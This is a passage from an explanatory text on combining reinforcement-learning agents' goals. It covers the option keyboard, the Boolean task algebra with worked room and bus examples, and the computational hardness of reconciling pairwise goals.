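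Later work has made the method more flexible. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) gives performance guarantees even for tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums of the chosen features. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) states the basic guarantee for any set of policies and any reward function.

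*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of learning systems with several levels, explains that the option keyboard adds an arbitrator. The arbitrator chooses a set of weights, such as 3 for deliveries and −0.5 for distance, and the members then choose actions by generalised policy improvement until the arbitrator picks new weights. This is more flexible than Arbi-Q, whose arbitrator can only put one member in charge. The option keyboard's arbitrator can also choose blends of the members' goals, though it still judges which blend is best by its own goal.

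### And, or and not

Weighted sums are awkward for goals such as "fetch something that is blue and square". *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) showed how a system that has learned a few such tasks can perform any task that combines them using "and", "or" and "not", without further learning.

Ordinary action values don't contain enough information for this. Suppose one member has learned to fetch blue objects and another to fetch squares. A blue circle is two steps away, a beige square three steps and a blue square eight. Each member's values depend only on the nearest object it wants, so neither member has information about the blue square. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore gave each member extended values Q(s, g, a), with a separate value for each goal g. These members also learn the way to goals that their task doesn't reward,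 because they receive a large penalty for ending anywhere except at g. The values combine as follows:

- "A or B" has the value max(Q_A, Q_B).
- "A and B" has the value min(Q_A, Q_B).
- "Not A" has the value Q_all + Q_none − Q_A.

Q_all is for the task where every goal is good, and Q_none is for the task where every goal is bad. To act, the system looks for the action and goal with the highest combined value.

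In one experiment, an agent in a building with four rooms learned two tasks, going to either top room and going to either left room. Suppose reaching a good room is worth 2 and a bad one −0.1. The table shows how the rule produces a task that neither member learned.

| Task | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Left | 2 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.1 |
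| Top or left | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Top and left | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Not (top and left) | −0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Top or left, but not both | −0.1 | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |

The last row is the exclusive-or, which a sum of single-variable members couldn't express. Two tasks can distinguish four rooms, and any set of those rooms can be the goal, so the agent can perform 2⁴ = 16 tasks. In general, K well-chosen tasks distinguish up to 2^K goals and give 2^(2^K) combinations, which is 256 for three tasks and 65,536 for four. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method in a video game. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the system could collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both, without further training.

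These numbers depend on restrictive assumptions. All the tasks must take place in the same world, every action must have a predictable result, and the tasks may differ only in the rewards for reaching goals. The full algebra also requires those rewards to have just two possible values. Reaching a goal ends the task, so "top and left" means the one room that is both, not a visit to a top room and then a left one. A later method, Skill Machines, chains such tasks together for errands with several steps.

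Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that a system doesn't need separate members for "top" or "left" if its actions have predictable results. In that case, the best route to a room is the same whether or not the task rewards that room. For each goal, the values in any task therefore match those in Q_all if the goal is good and those in Q_none if it is bad. A system that has learned these two functions can perform any task by choosing the right one for each goal.

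In grids with up to 16 rooms, this shortcut reached the best policy sooner than combining separately learned tasks. In the video game, it needed less training in total. Each task is a choice of which goals to tick on a list, so 16 rooms allow 65,536 tasks, and selecting one takes only 16 bits. The complexity is in the selection, as it was with the switch that had an entry for every situation.

### Acting on the combined goal

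A cluster can represent a utility function and still be unable to act well on it. Suppose the robot whose target is 1 kilometre has two routes. One is always 1 kilometre long. The other is 0 kilometres if a gate is shut and 2 kilometres if it is open, and the gate is equally likely to be shut or open. The parcel member and the charge member each have an expected utility of 1 for both routes, so an arbitrator that ranks routes by the smaller of the two expected utilities has no preference. Yet the second route always misses the target, so its utility is 0 whether the gate is open or shut.

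To choose correctly, the arbitrator needs the possible distances, not just the members' expected utilities. Sums don't have this problem, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This property restricts Harsanyi's group to a weighted sum. But a sum can express an interaction only if some member already observes all the variables involved. A designer can instead use minimums and maximums to create targets that no member has, but these can go wrong when the arbitrator applies them to expected utilities.

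Chance also breaks the Boolean task algebra. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give an example that works like a bus network. There are three stops and seven buses, one for each set of stops. Each bus goes to a random stop in its set, and a bus that serves k stops costs 0.5/k² points. Reaching a stop the robot wants is worth 1. If it wants to reach A or B, three of its options are:

| Bus | Chance of reaching A or B | Fare | Expected value |
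|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A or B | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| A, B or C | 0.667 | 0.056 | 0.611 |

The bus that serves exactly A and B is best, but members that have each learned to reach one of these stops take the bus to their own stop. The algebra's rule for "or" picks the better of these two plans, so it misses the best bus and gets 0.5. Each set of wanted stops has its own best bus, so with 20 stops there are 1,048,575 different best choices.

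Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that no rule based on maximums or averages over a small set of value functions can work in general. Their example doesn't fully support this, because averaging the two members' values finds the right bus as long as neither member penalises the other's stop. But averaging works there only because the ride ends the task. In longer tasks, the members' forecasts can conflict, as they did in the waiting example. The loss in score may also be moderate in practice. When the agent in the grid of 16 rooms sometimes slipped in the wrong direction, combined policies scored close to the best possible if slips were rare and fell further behind as slips became more common.

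Even with no chance involved, the best outcome can be hard to find. Uckelman and colleagues show that finding it is easy if each goal involves a single variable, because the arbitrator can settle each variable separately. Once goals can involve two variables, checking whether any outcome reaches a given total is NP-complete. Suppose the robot has to divide 100 parcels between two compartments, and each member wants one particular pair of parcels kept apart. Any member can satisfy its own goal at once, but there are about 10³⁰ ways to load the parcels, and satisfying as many members as possible may require an impractically long search. The whole is then far more complex than any of its parts in the third sense of complexity.

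The cluster can still do fairly well with a simple rule, which is to move a parcel to the other compartment whenever this satisfies more members than it upsets. Each move increases the number of satisfied members by at least one. There are only 4,950 pairs of parcels, so if each pair has at most one member, the process stops after at most 4,950 moves. By then, every parcel is apart from at least half of the parcels that members want to separate it from, because otherwise moving it would help. At least half of the members are therefore satisfied, so the cluster gets at least half the best possible total without finding the best loading. An observer who saw only the result might still conclude that the cluster cared about some pairs and not others.
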